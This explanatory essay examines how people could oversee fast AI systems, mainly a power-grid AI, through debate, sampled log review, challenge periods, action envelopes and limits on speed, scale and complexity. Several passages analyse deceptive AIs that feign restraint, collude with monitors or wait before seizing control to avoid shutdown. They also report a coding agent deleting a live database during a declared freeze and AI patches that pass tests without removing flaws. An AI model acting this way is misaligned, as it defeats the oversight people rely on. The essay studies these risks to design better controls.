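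An explanation in words can also differ from the proof that the computer checked. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result did not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof can still be correct, but it doesn't show that the written argument is. Officials would have the same problem if a grid AI gave them a plain-language reason for an action along with a formal proof they couldn't read.

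Mathematicians at least had exact definitions to start from. Some terms of an agreement with a grid AI are nearly as exact. The AI could prove that a plan never puts more than the rated load on any power line, although the proof would be only as reliable as its model of the grid. But the AI has also agreed to let elected officials decide who goes without power in a shortage, and nobody knows how to define that exactly. A rule that no district may lose power without an official's signature comes close, but the AI could obey it and still schedule repairs so that officials could safely cut off only one district whenever power ran short, leaving them no choice but to sign.

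### Debate

Debate is meant to help with questions that people can judge but not define exactly. Two AIs argue opposite sides, and their training rewards whichever one convinces a human judge. As *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains, the AIs break a hard problem into simpler ones until they reach one the judge can decide directly. For example, one AI might write a change to a program while the other looks for flaws in it, so that an expert doesn't have to review the whole change.

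The grid AI claims that its plan will keep every hospital supplied. If a second AI finds a combination of faults that would cut off a hospital, it only has to name that combination, and an engineer can check that one case. But if the grid AI's argument is obfuscated, both AIs may be unable to tell which of its 1,000 supporting claims is false.

Prover-estimator debate is designed for this situation. One AI, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each claim is true. The prover then chooses an estimate and argues that it is too high or too low. In the hospital example, the estimator might give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9 percent. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only about 37 percent, so the estimator can show the officials, without finding the flaw, that they should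 not rely on the plan.

However, an honest prover could lose the same way. Even if all 1,000 claims were true, the estimator could rate each one a tenth of a percentage point too low. Each error would be hard to dispute, but together they would make the plan look doubtful. The method is therefore useful only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* adds that safety does not depend on stability, because an honest estimator can still defeat an incorrect argument. In theory, then, officials would not have to accept bad plans, though they might reject some good ones.

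That guarantee holds only on average over many claims, and the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's in complicated ways. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) improves on both points with a protocol in which each side does best by being honest whatever the other does, and the critic can find a flaw in any individual claim that is wrong. This matters to the officials because a method that works on average could still fail on a single harmful decision.

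*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves a limit on all such methods. If a protocol treats human judgement as a black box, which it can consult but not analyse, finding the flawed claim may take a number of judgements proportional to ρ^d, which grows exponentially with the depth of the argument, d. If ρ were 3, an argument five levels deep would need about 243 judgements, and one ten levels deep about 59,000.

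The experiments are much simpler than the theory. In 2024 Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate questions about stories that the human judges had not read. The judges picked the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the story nor a debate. This is encouraging, but the judges could have answered the questions unaided if they had read the stories, whereas officials might not understand a grid AI's plan even after reading all of it.

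Debate also fails if the critic doesn't try to win. Two copies of the same AI might overlook each other's breaches, and the judge would then hear no objection. Even without that problem, a human judge who spent an hour on each debate could hear only about 2,000 a year, roughly the number of actions the grid AI takes in a minute.

### Records examined afterwards

The AI could instead work at full speed and keep a complete record for people to examine later. They might read all of it or only a random sample. If they examine a share q of its actions and recognise every breach they see, each breach has a chance of 1 − q of escaping notice. The chance of catching at least one of n breaches is therefore

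1 − (1 − q)^n

| Breaches | 1% examined | 5% examined | 20% examined | 50% examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 89.3% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A 5 percent sample would almost certainly expose an AI that broke its word 100 times, but it would miss a single breach 19 times out of 20. At one minute per action, officials would need about 440 reviewers for the sample, compared with nearly 9,000 for a full review.

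With fewer staff, sampling quickly becomes useless. Twenty reviewers who can together study 80 actions an hour would see 0.064 percent of the 125,000 that the AI takes in that time. The AI would have to commit about 4,700 breaches before they had a 95 percent chance of catching even one. If careless reviewers recognise only 60 percent of the breaches they see, a 5 percent sample is no better than a 3 percent sample reviewed perfectly. The formula also assumes that the record is complete and that the AI cannot predict which actions people will examine.

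A large enough penalty could make up for a low chance of detection. Suppose the officials check a 5 percent sample, and an AI they catch gains nothing from its breach and also receives a penalty. If the AI cared only about its expected gain, a penalty more than 19 times what it stood to gain would deter even a single breach. That might work for an AI that favours one supplier in a contract, but not for one whose single breach gave it control of the grid, since the officials could no longer impose the penalty.

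For claims exact enough to prove, computer scientists can catch a single mistake by checking a small sample. They rewrite the proof so that an error anywhere in it affects a large part of the text, and a checker that reads a few randomly chosen bits will then probably notice the error, however long the proof is. An ordinary record of an AI's actions does not spread errors in this way. If the AI improperly favoured one district one afternoon, the evidence may be in a single entry, which a small sample could easily miss.

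Other AIs could read every entry and pass the suspicious ones to people, which would remove the gaps that sampling leaves. AI companies already use AI to oversee AI. But people would need some reason to trust the overseers, which might miss the same things as the AI they watch or cooperate with it. If people checked the overseers' work by hand, they would again be limited by how much they can review.

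Even a perfect review of the record comes after the AI has acted. Regulators took nearly five months to explain a few minutes of trading in May 2010. Their explanation helped them write better rules, but if an AI wrongly cut off a hospital in May and an official learned of it in October, it would be too late to help the patients.

### Challenge periods

With a challenge period, an AI announces an action at once, but the action takes effect only after a delay, during which people can object. Some networks built on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain together, already work this way. Optimistic rollups process payments outside the Ethereum blockchain and post summaries to it, and Ethereum treats each summary as correct unless somebody proves otherwise.

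Withdrawals from a rollup have to wait about seven days. As Spark's *withdrawal delay* explains, anyone on the network can use that time to submit a fraud proof, which shows that a summary of the rollup's transactions is wrong. A valid proof reverses the summary and blocks the withdrawal. Payments within the rollup don't have to wait, so the network delays only the step it could not undo. The check needs only one honest person to be watching, provided that person can get a proof onto the network.

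A dispute is a kind of interactive proof. On Arbitrum, a large rollup, the two sides need about 70 steps to narrow their disagreement to one operation, which Ethereum can check itself. Computers could complete those steps in much less than a week. The seven-day period was meant to give people time to respond and was never based on the number of steps, according to notes from a call of the L2 Interop Working Group.

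They might need that time because an attacker who controlled most of the ether (Ethereum's currency) that the network's operators put up as deposits could keep their fraud proofs off the ledger. *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* considers a dispute of 70 moves in which each side has seven days for all its moves. The honest side has to make about 35 of them, so an attacker who delayed each one by about five hours could use up its seven days.

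If people are willing to ignore attacks of that strength, the delay can be shorter. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* argues that five days would then be enough for rollups at an intermediate stage of development, with one day to resolve economic attacks and four to recover from network delays. It keeps the minimum at seven days for the most mature rollups. Spark's *Optimistic Rollup* describes third parties that advance the money for a fee, so that users who don't want to wait can leave within minutes. This is possible because money is interchangeable, but nobody could give a town the results of a decision early while officials might still overturn it.

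An AI running a power grid could give a month's notice before closing a power station, but it could not wait even a minute to make the adjustments that keep supply and demand in balance.

A delay also doesn't let people review more actions. If the AI announced 125,000 actions an hour and carried out each one a week later, 21 million would always be pending. Reviewers who could study 80 an hour would still review only 0.064 percent of the actions. Rollups avoid this problem because software can recheck every payment and show that a summary is wrong. Software could not determine whether an AI had made a decision that belonged to the officials, so people would have to find the doubtful actions among the 21 million and judge them.

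### What slowing adds

Suppose the grid AI plans to close a small substation and supply a village through a longer line. It proves that no line will be overloaded, a second AI finds no flaw in the proof, and nothing in the agreement forbids the closure. Then a nurse reads the plan and points out that three people in the village use ventilators at home, and that the new line crosses a valley where storms often bring down trees. The officials had no rule about this and may not have realised they wanted one.

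A review of the records might have revealed the same problem, but perhaps only after a storm. A challenge period would have given the nurse time to object, but she would have needed to find the plan and understand it. She could hardly have done that if it were one of 21 million pending actions and described the village only as loads and voltages. Limits on speed and scale keep the number of plans low enough for people to read them, and a limit on complexity lets a nurse see what a plan would do to her patients.

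Officials could also use automated checks so that they need to slow down less of the AI's work. Suppose all but 80 of the 125,000 actions an hour are small adjustments, and a program can prove that each one stays within bounds the officials have set. The AI could make those adjustments at full speed while 20 reviewers followed the other 80 actions. The bounds would have to cover the combined effect of the adjustments as well as each adjustment. Otherwise the AI could move reserve power away from one district in thousands of small steps, each within its bounds, until that district was the only one to lose power in a shortage.

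## Which domains would need the limits?

The need for human-paced limits depends on the domain and the task. Officials who let an AI that helps run a power grid make small adjustments at full speed, and follow only the rest of its work, have decided that those adjustments don't need the limits. A limit that protects defendants in court would achieve little in mathematics, and it could kill a heart patient whose defibrillator had to wait for approval.

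### Four tests

The first test is whether people can undo the harm. An editor can restore a Wikipedia article in seconds, but a patient's death from a wrong dose is permanent. Many harms are only partly reversible. A council that wrongly stops someone's housing benefit can repay the money, but may not be able to get back the flat they lost in the meantime.

The second test is whether harm would become serious before people could notice it, decide what to do and stop it. If a faulty AI would take six hours to drain a reservoir, engineers who need one hour to close the gates have enough time. If it would take ten minutes, they don't, and slowing the AI would help. But slowing an AI makes things worse when its job is to prevent a danger that comes from somewhere else. The test therefore has to cover both the harm an AI might cause and the harm it might fail to stop.

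The third test is whether people can check the results afterwards. They won't undo a mistake they never notice, so passing the first test matters little without passing this one. A formal proof is easy to check, but a prison sentence is much harder because there is no list of correct sentences to compare it with.

The fourth test is whether people are entitled to understand and contest a decision, even a good one. Suppose an AI judged guilt correctly in 999 cases out of 1,000, more often than any jury. Most legal systems would still let defendants hear the case against them and answer it, and many people would say that a state owes an explanation to anyone it locks up, even if the verdict is right. Someone who cares only about accuracy might object that innocent people are safer with the more accurate court. But the figure of 999 would be hard to establish without examining the AI's reasons,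 because in many trials nobody ever learns the truth for certain.

An AI can work at full speed if people can notice its mistakes and undo them before they spread. Being able to undo the harm matters less when people can check a result before they use it. But if people have a right to understand and contest a decision, that alone is enough to justify limits.

### The action envelope

Most domains include some actions that need limits and others that don't. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes separating them in software security with an "action envelope". An accountable person decides in advance which kinds of action an AI may take at machine speed, and within what bounds. The organisation must be able to reverse each of these actions quickly enough that a mistake would be tolerable. The AI takes them immediately, and people audit them afterwards. Anything outside the envelope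 waits for approval, and if it can't wait, the AI may not do it.

An AI that defends a company's network might block a suspicious address for an hour without human approval. If the address belonged to a customer, they would regain access when the block expired. But the AI would need approval to change the code that checks passwords, because a mistake there could let intruders in and do lasting damage.

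Ghanem bases how much freedom an AI should have on five properties of an action: how bad a mistake would be, whether people can reverse it, how quickly someone has to decide, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the information the AI acts on. Reversibility matters most, because it "converts an error into a cost". None of the five corresponds to the fourth test. However, Ghanem leaves it to people to decide what the system is for, answer for what it does and stop it, and only people may change the envelope.

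Ghanem describes an incident that shows why reversibility matters. In 2025 an agent on a coding platform deleted a live database, although its user had declared a freeze on changes. The user recovered the data from a stored copy. The company that runs the platform then separated the agent's workspace from live data and improved its tools for reversing changes.

Ghanem reports no experiment that tests the proposed envelope. Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions, people who audit a sample from a well-designed envelope will catch more errors than people who approve every action, but nobody has measured this directly. Ghanem also warns that physical systems need separate treatment because people often can't reverse what happens in them. A grid AI can close a switch it opened a minute earlier, but a hospital may have been without power for that minute. Outside software, people should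 therefore consider an action reversible only if they can undo its effects, not just reset the equipment.

### Eight domains

The table applies the four tests to the harm that an AI might cause or fail to prevent in eight domains. The entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Domain | Can people undo the harm? | Is it too fast for them to stop? | Can they check afterwards? | Are they entitled to contest the decision? | What follows |
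|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | No | Yes | Too late | Yes | People decide, with simple advice |
| Courts and lawmaking | Partly | Rarely | Poorly | Yes | Full limits |
| Political persuasion | Rarely | Often | Poorly | Yes | Full limits, especially on scale |
| Medicine | Often not | Sometimes | Partly, through trials | Yes | Limits on treatment, envelope for emergencies |
| Power-grid protection | Settings yes, blackouts no | Yes | Mostly | Over who loses power | Envelope for faults, limits on rationing |
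| Cyber defence | Blocks yes, data theft no | Yes | Mostly | Sometimes | Envelope for blocking, limits on lasting changes |
| Mathematics | Yes | No | Yes, with formal proofs | No | No limits |
| Streets and homes | Injuries no | Often | Partly | Yes | Full limits, especially on speed |

Mathematics has the weakest case for limits. A wrong proof harms hardly anyone, and a computer can check a formal one. Mathematicians might like an AI to slow down so that they can enjoy and understand its work, but they have no right to insist on it. The case is stronger for results that matter outside mathematics, such as a fast way to factor large numbers, which would threaten the encryption that banks use.

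Nuclear command is at the other extreme. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. Both are political statements without inspections. The 2022 statement is broader because it also covers the information that leaders receive. If an AI filtered the radar and satellite data, a president might make the final decision but see only one option that looked reasonable.

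A limit on speed can't give that president more time, since a long-range missile arrives in about half an hour. But a limit on complexity can still help. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The warning was simple enough for the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to question. He judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

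Courts usually have time to slow down, and the EU's AI Act already includes some requirements for human oversight. The Act treats AI that helps judges interpret facts and law as high-risk. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them, and the overseers must be made aware of their tendency to trust machines too much. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the EU has delayed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The paper also finds the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to agents meant to work largely without people.

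The Act sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. An AI might draft 1,000 judgments a day, while a judge who spent half an hour on each could read 16. Human-paced limits would restrict the AI to 16 a day or require more judges. The Act's list of high-risk uses also omits drafting laws, where complexity is a particular danger. Legislators would need more than ten hours just to read a bill of 150,000 words, and longer to work out how its clauses affect one another.

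Political persuasion depends much more on scale. A campaign worker might talk to 40 voters in a day, but an AI could hold ten million private conversations in an evening, each about whatever worries that voter most. Even if every conversation were polite and accurate, opponents couldn't answer arguments they never heard, and nobody could work out afterwards which conversations had changed the result. The AI Act lists systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, but it does not cap the number of conversations. A limit on scale might let a campaign use only as many agents as its rivals and journalists could monitor. Voters who ask an AI to explain a tax proposal are in a different position, and making them wait a week for an answer would do more harm than good.

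In medicine, too, the need for limits depends on how quickly a decision must be made. An implanted defibrillator has to restart a heart within seconds, so doctors set its bounds in advance and let it act alone. The choice between surgery and medication can usually wait a day, and patients have a right to understand it before they consent. An AI that recommended treatments would therefore work slowly enough for the patient to ask questions.

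An AI that helps run a power grid may need the limits for some decisions and not for others. When a tree falls on a power line, equipment has to cut the line off within about a tenth of a second to prevent damage, which is too fast for an official to approve. Deciding which district goes without power in a long shortage takes hours, and the residents may want to object. The AI Act gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to an explanation, but it exempts critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. That exemption makes sense for cutting off a damaged line, but much less sense for choosing which district loses power.

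Streets and homes need limits mainly because the people in them have not agreed to work with machines and can't easily leave. Factories keep robots at a safe distance from trained adults, but a delivery robot meets children and people who may not notice it approaching. Moving slowly gives them time to step aside. A town could also limit the number of robots to what its residents could keep track of, because 2,000 robots with cameras would be something like a surveillance system, even if each one moved slowly.

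### Cyber defence

Cyber defence is the hardest of these domains to limit because the AI has an opponent who will not slow down. Ghanem describes a 2016 contest in which automated systems found, exploited and repaired software flaws within seconds. If an intruder copies 100 megabytes a second and a defender needs ten minutes to get approval to block the intruder, the intruder will leave with 60 gigabytes that the defender cannot get back.

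An action envelope deals with much of this problem. The defending AI can block addresses and disconnect infected computers immediately, and people can reverse any mistakes later. Ghanem would let it disconnect a working server at machine speed only if the organisation had tested a way to restore the server automatically. That condition matters because an attacker could, for example, make a hospital's computers look infected and trick the AI into disconnecting them all.

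Speed is less useful for finding and repairing flaws before an attack, because people have to confirm that a flaw in real software matters and that a repair won't break anything else. This checking now limits how quickly flaws are fixed, even though AI can do much of the other work. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, automated systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced acceptable repairs for most of those.

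Project Glasswing shows how far AI models can outpace the people who check their work. Anthropic started the project in April 2026 to find security flaws with its Claude models. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and use. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2 percent to be real. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

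Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws in November. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the ledger listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the maintainers, the people who look after each program. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number of possible flaws rose by 11,813 from early September to early November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

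The figure of 217 probably makes the repairs look slower than they were. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. That is still only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported. Some reports were also recent, and repairs take time. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The ledger also leaves out flaws that Anthropic's commercial partners find in their own products. Some of those partners seem to be keeping up better. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many repairs as usual.

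Incorrect reports also take up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic's models. He found that 19 did not describe security flaws and confirmed six as minor flaws. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to respond, which was in effect a request for a human-paced limit. Anthropic has since offered unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them, and its *OSS Scanner* recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with serious reports.

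Limiting how fast an AI reports software flaws would not necessarily slow repairs. Suppose a project's maintainers can fix two flaws a week and an AI reports ten. After 13 weeks, they will have fixed 26 and have 104 waiting. Researchers commonly publish the details of a flaw after 90 days, so attackers could soon read about flaws that nobody had fixed. If the AI reported only the two most serious flaws each week, the maintainers would fix just as many and spend less time sorting through reports. But the other flaws would still exist, and an attacker with a similar AI might find them.

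Faster repairs would make the software safer sooner, and AI can write them, but people still need to check them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two models from the first half of 2026 on six serious and complicated flaws (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models rarely fixed a flaw completely without changing how the program worked. Some of their repairs passed the tests without removing the cause, so a maintainer who relied only on automated tests would have accepted them. Newer models may do better, and the DARPA contest shows that AI can repair simpler flaws.

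A defending AI should therefore search for flaws and block attacks at full speed, but slow down when it sends reports to maintainers or makes lasting changes to software. More maintainers, or better ways to check repairs, would let it do these faster too.

### Zones for people and machines

An AI could search at full speed on its own computers and slow down only where its work reaches people. Some writers have imagined a geographic boundary between these two kinds of activity.

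In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, MIT physicist Max Tegmark describes several possible futures, including one in which property rights keep the peace and the Earth has three kinds of zone. Machine zones contain automated factories and computers but no biological life. In mixed zones, people live alongside robots, uploaded minds and human-machine combinations. Human-only zones ban both machines at least as intelligent as people and people enhanced by technology. Their residents are richer and healthier than people today but understand little of what happens in the other zones. Tegmark questions whether the arrangement would last, since machines much more intelligent than people might stop respecting people's property.

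In *Robot* (1999), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed limits that would apply on Earth but not in space. In his scenario, people stay on Earth and live on taxes paid by automated companies, whose conduct they control by law. Those who want to enhance themselves beyond a set limit must give up their legal status as humans and leave, with enough money to settle in space. He considered superintelligence that grows without restraint too dangerous for Earth but thought there was plenty of room for it elsewhere.

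Tegmark and Moravec mainly sort beings by what they are, while human-paced limits depend on how an AI behaves. A very capable AI could enter a town under human-paced limits if it acted slowly and simply there, but it could not enter Tegmark's human-only zone. People in the town could therefore benefit from the AI's help, but guards would find the limits harder to enforce than a ban on entry because they would have to watch what the AI did after it arrived.

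*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* makes the more extreme request that everyone now alive be able to move to a galaxy where artificial general intelligence (AGI) is banned forever. ("Fooming" is slang for an AI improving itself very rapidly.) Nothing from the rest of the universe could affect life there, and settlers would wake up on a planet as much like the Earth before AGI as possible. Nobody outside would save them, even if they were about to kill themselves with an engineered disease. Milder versions would ban AGI for only 100 or 1,000 years, or let AI prevent unwanted deaths.

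Even this galaxy would contain AI, because something has to enforce the ban. That AI would probably have to stay more capable than the settlers forever, so they would depend on an AI they could not follow. It would also have to decide many difficult cases, such as how far people could add machines to their own brains. The proposal is mainly useful for showing how much it would take to keep AI's influence out completely. A reader replied that people who don't want to deal with AI should have a buffer from it, but feared that humanity would split into a million or more separate galaxies. This reader wanted something between perfect isolation and forcing everyone into an AI-filled future, and human-paced limits would fit that description.

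### Effects that cross the boundary

What an AI does in one place changes lives in others, even where AI is banned. Suppose a town bans all AI, and an AI abroad takes three days to design a medicine that adds ten years to most people's lives. If the town buys the medicine, pensions will have to last ten years longer and young people will wait longer for jobs and houses. If the town refuses it, residents will die of diseases that people elsewhere survive.

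Prices can have the same effect even if no one chooses to import anything. If AI traders abroad push up the price of wheat, the town's baker pays more for flour and may never learn why. Inspections at the town's border would not catch this, because there would be nothing to inspect.

One response is to limit only the actions an AI takes inside the boundary. Officials can count these actions and see who is affected, which makes the rule fairly easy to apply. But an AI could do its complicated work outside and bring in a simple result. It might simulate a million versions of a rent law and propose the one that most favours a particular landlord. People could easily read the result without learning why the AI had chosen it, as with the AI that picked one bus timetable out of 1,000.

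The other approach is to limit whatever enters, however it was made. Regulators already do this with medicines. They require evidence from trials before anyone can sell a medicine, but they don't watch every step in the laboratory. The AI Act also applies to AI systems outside the EU if their output is used inside it, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. Research could still run at full speed, but its results would have to wait for people to examine them. If AI laboratories submitted 1,000 medicines and a regulator could assess 50 a year, it would take 20 years to assess them all.

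An entry rule also requires officials to know what is entering. Nannini and colleagues advise companies that sell agents in Europe to start by fully listing each agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A similar list would show officials where an AI's work crosses into the human domain. It would probably cover the medicine and the rent law but miss the price of wheat, because thousands of traders contribute to that price and none of them sends it to the baker.

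For effects like this, people can slow the change where it reaches them. Many households pay a fixed rate for electricity, although its wholesale price changes throughout the day. The supplier absorbs the changes, so the household has to understand only one new price a year. A town could similarly limit landlords to one rent change a year, however often an AI recalculated the rent. This gives people time to adjust, but it only delays a lasting increase until the next yearly change.

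Both actions and entries would need limits, and people could use the four tests to decide how strict each limit should be. A formal proof could usually cross the boundary freely. A medicine would wait for trials, and a proposed law until residents had understood the reasons for it and had a chance to object. Ghanem's rule that only people may change an action envelope should apply to the boundary too. Otherwise a grid AI could get around its limits by moving its planning to computers abroad.

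## Is an AI's choice to be slow evidence of good faith?

An AI that keeps to limits it could break may be acting in good faith, but a dishonest AI might do the same. If an AI that planned to seize the power grid would also hold itself to 80 actions an hour, officials who counted 80 would learn nothing about an AI's intentions.

### Spence's job market

Employers face a similar problem when they hire people whose abilities they can't observe. The economist Michael Spence modelled it in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, some applicants will produce 1 unit of value and others 2. Applicants can spend money, time and effort on an education, which doesn't make them more productive. A less productive applicant has to spend twice as much in total as a more productive one to get the same education.

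Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with an education that would cost a less productive applicant 1.5, and pays 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants would keep 0.5 with the education and 1 without it, so they don't get it. More productive applicants pay half as much for it, 0.75, so they get it and keep 1.25 instead of 1. The employer then finds that educated workers are more productive and has no reason to change the pay scale. Education distinguishes the two groups as long as it would cost a less productive applicant between 1 and 2. Everyone would get it if that cost were below 1, and nobody would if it were above 2. If it cost both kinds of applicant the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing about their productivity.

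So an honest AI can set itself apart only by doing something from which a dishonest AI would lose more or gain less. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), the condition is that an imitator would lose at least as much by sending the signal as it would gain by passing for the better kind.

AI has already weakened one signal by reducing the effort needed to produce it. On Freelancer.com, a cover letter tailored to the job used to tell employers something about the applicant, because writing one took effort. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that when some workers got an AI tool that wrote the letters, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 percent, and employers paid more attention to work histories. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to model a market in which writing no longer takes effort.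 In that model, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19 percent less often than before, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

Slow conduct could lose its value as evidence in the same way. If officials gave contracts only to AIs that acted slowly, every developer would have a reason to train its AI to act slowly around people, whatever its other traits.

### What officials can infer

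Officials can use Bayes' rule to work out how much an AI's choice to slow down should change their minds:

odds of honesty afterwards = odds before × (chance an honest AI slows down ÷ chance a deceptive AI slows down)

Suppose an AI is equally likely to be honest or deceptive before we see whether it slows down. If honest and deceptive AIs would both slow down 90 percent of the time, seeing it slow down leaves the odds even. If honest AIs would do so 90 percent of the time but deceptive ones only 30 percent, the odds of honesty rise to three to one, a probability of 75 percent.

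| Honest AI slows down | Deceptive AI slows down | Probability of honesty if it slows down | Probability of honesty if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 90% | 31% | 86% |

The result also depends on the officials' initial estimate. If they had thought that only one AI in ten was honest, the evidence that raised their estimate from 50 to 75 percent would have raised it from 10 to 25 percent.

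A long record of slow conduct is weaker evidence of honesty than it might seem, because a deceptive AI with a plan doesn't decide anew each day whether to be slow. If it did, with a 30 percent chance of choosing to be slow each time, five slow days would raise the odds of honesty to 243 to one. But if 30 percent of deceptive AIs are willing to stay slow for as long as it takes, they will still be slow after five years, and the officials will still be 75 percent confident that the AI is honest.

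Officials could also mistake an honest AI for a deceptive one. An honest AI developing a drug might refuse to slow down because a delay would cost patients' lives, while a deceptive AI that doesn't care about the patients might agree at once. If 40 percent of honest AIs and 90 percent of deceptive ones would slow down, officials should trust an AI less when it agrees, as the last row of the table shows.

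Officials can reduce this risk by asking an AI to slow down when little depends on its speed, such as when it is planning next year's grid repairs rather than responding to a storm. They can also let the AI object. An honest AI could explain how many people would die because of the limit, and still keep to it while officials reconsidered. A deceptive AI could also claim that the matter was urgent, so officials would need to check its figures.

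These percentages are made up. Nobody has measured how often a deceptive AI far more capable than people would slow down, so officials would have to estimate it from what such an AI would lose by slowing down.

### What a deceiver loses by waiting

Some deceptive AIs would lose almost nothing by acting slowly. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a hostile AI might spend years gathering resources, knowledge and influence before it did anything openly hostile. It might never die, so it could wait. If all its gains come after it takes control, a few decades of acting slowly would be a small loss.

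An AI that cheats a little every day loses more by acting slowly than one planning a takeover. If it steers contracts to a favoured supplier, for example, it loses part of its profit whenever it acts slowly enough for people to follow. Slow conduct is therefore better evidence against petty cheating than against a planned takeover, though people have more to fear from a takeover.

Slowing down also hinders a deceptive AI more if its plan depends on acting quickly in human affairs. An AI trying to buy up the country's spare transformers before anyone noticed might need to make 10,000 purchases in an afternoon. At 80 actions an hour, the purchases would take more than five days, and somebody would probably notice. But the limit would hardly hinder an AI trying to win over one minister over ten years.

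Waiting is also riskier when rivals are catching up or people are building defences. Suppose an AI has a 40 percent chance of taking control this year and would have a 60 percent chance next year. In the meantime, people might discover its plan or a stronger AI might displace it. Waiting improves its chances only if the combined risk of these is below a third. If people use the year to build defences, so that its chance next year is only 42 percent, that risk must be below about 5 percent. More deceptive AIs would then act immediately, so an AI that stayed slow would be more likely to be honest.

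Officials would take a large risk to get that evidence if the AIs that acted at once had a 40 percent chance of success. *The Cactus*, a forum post about competing AIs, describes a more hopeful case, in which an AI has a 10 percent chance of taking over and expects stronger AIs to stop it later. That AI might rebel early and fail, which would alert people and make things harder for any other AIs that were plotting.

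*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) quantifies the risk an AI takes by waiting. In its model, an AI earns a reward at every step, and people may shut it down at any step. It can end that risk by seizing control, with a one-time loss of reward. Suppose it values each step's reward 1 percent less than the previous one's, and the risk of shutdown is 1 percent per step. Cooperating is then worth about 50 steps' reward, and seizing control is worth 99 steps' reward minus the loss. The AI therefore seizes control if the loss is less than about 49 steps' reward. If the risk of shutdown falls to 0.1 percent, it does so only if the loss is less than about 8 steps' reward. If people never shut it down, it has no reason to seize control. Threatening to shut an AI down may therefore lead it to seize control. An AI that cares about people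 is different, because it treats harming them as too great a loss for any reward to justify.

Saklakov's model assumes that takeovers always succeed, so an AI should seize control immediately or never, and one that had cooperated for a year would be safe. If an attempt might fail today but succeed later, a deceptive AI has a reason to wait, and a year of cooperation is less reassuring than it is in the model.

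### Signals and commitments

A deceiver may also be willing to give up more to gain trust than an honest actor would. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine this problem between countries, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use overwhelming AI power to threaten their survival. Adversaries who weren't convinced might start a war before the United States gained that power.

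Suppose the United States would lose 10 units of value in a war, and dominating other countries would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would give up as much as 10 to reassure its adversaries and avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 110, because avoiding the war would also preserve its chance of dominance. The aggressive government would therefore make any sacrifice the restrained one would. Patell and Guest conclude that sacrifices a government makes whatever it does later can't show restraint, since an aggressive government would make them too and wait.

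An AI's choice to work slowly is usually weak evidence of good faith, because an AI that plans to break its word can make the same choice. An AI that runs a power grid, for example, loses the same amount of time by working slowly whether it later keeps its word or breaks it. An AI that hopes to seize the grid may want officials' trust more than one that only wants to run it well, so it may be more willing to work slowly.

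A penalty for breaking a promise works differently, because an actor that keeps its word never incurs it. If the penalty in the American example were more than 100, even an aggressive government would do better to leave other countries alone. Adversaries still couldn't tell which kind of government they faced, because both kinds would accept the penalty, but they would no longer need to know. Such a penalty is a commitment, an arrangement that penalizes breaking one's word or makes it impossible. Unlike a signal, a commitment can protect people even if they learn nothing from it.

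A penalty can also serve as a signal, but only under demanding conditions. In this example, the penalty would have to be at least 110, and an aggressive government would have to fear losing an unused lead at least as much as it feared war. Such a government would rather fight at once than accept the penalty, so a government that accepted it would be showing restraint. This is most likely when rivals are catching up.

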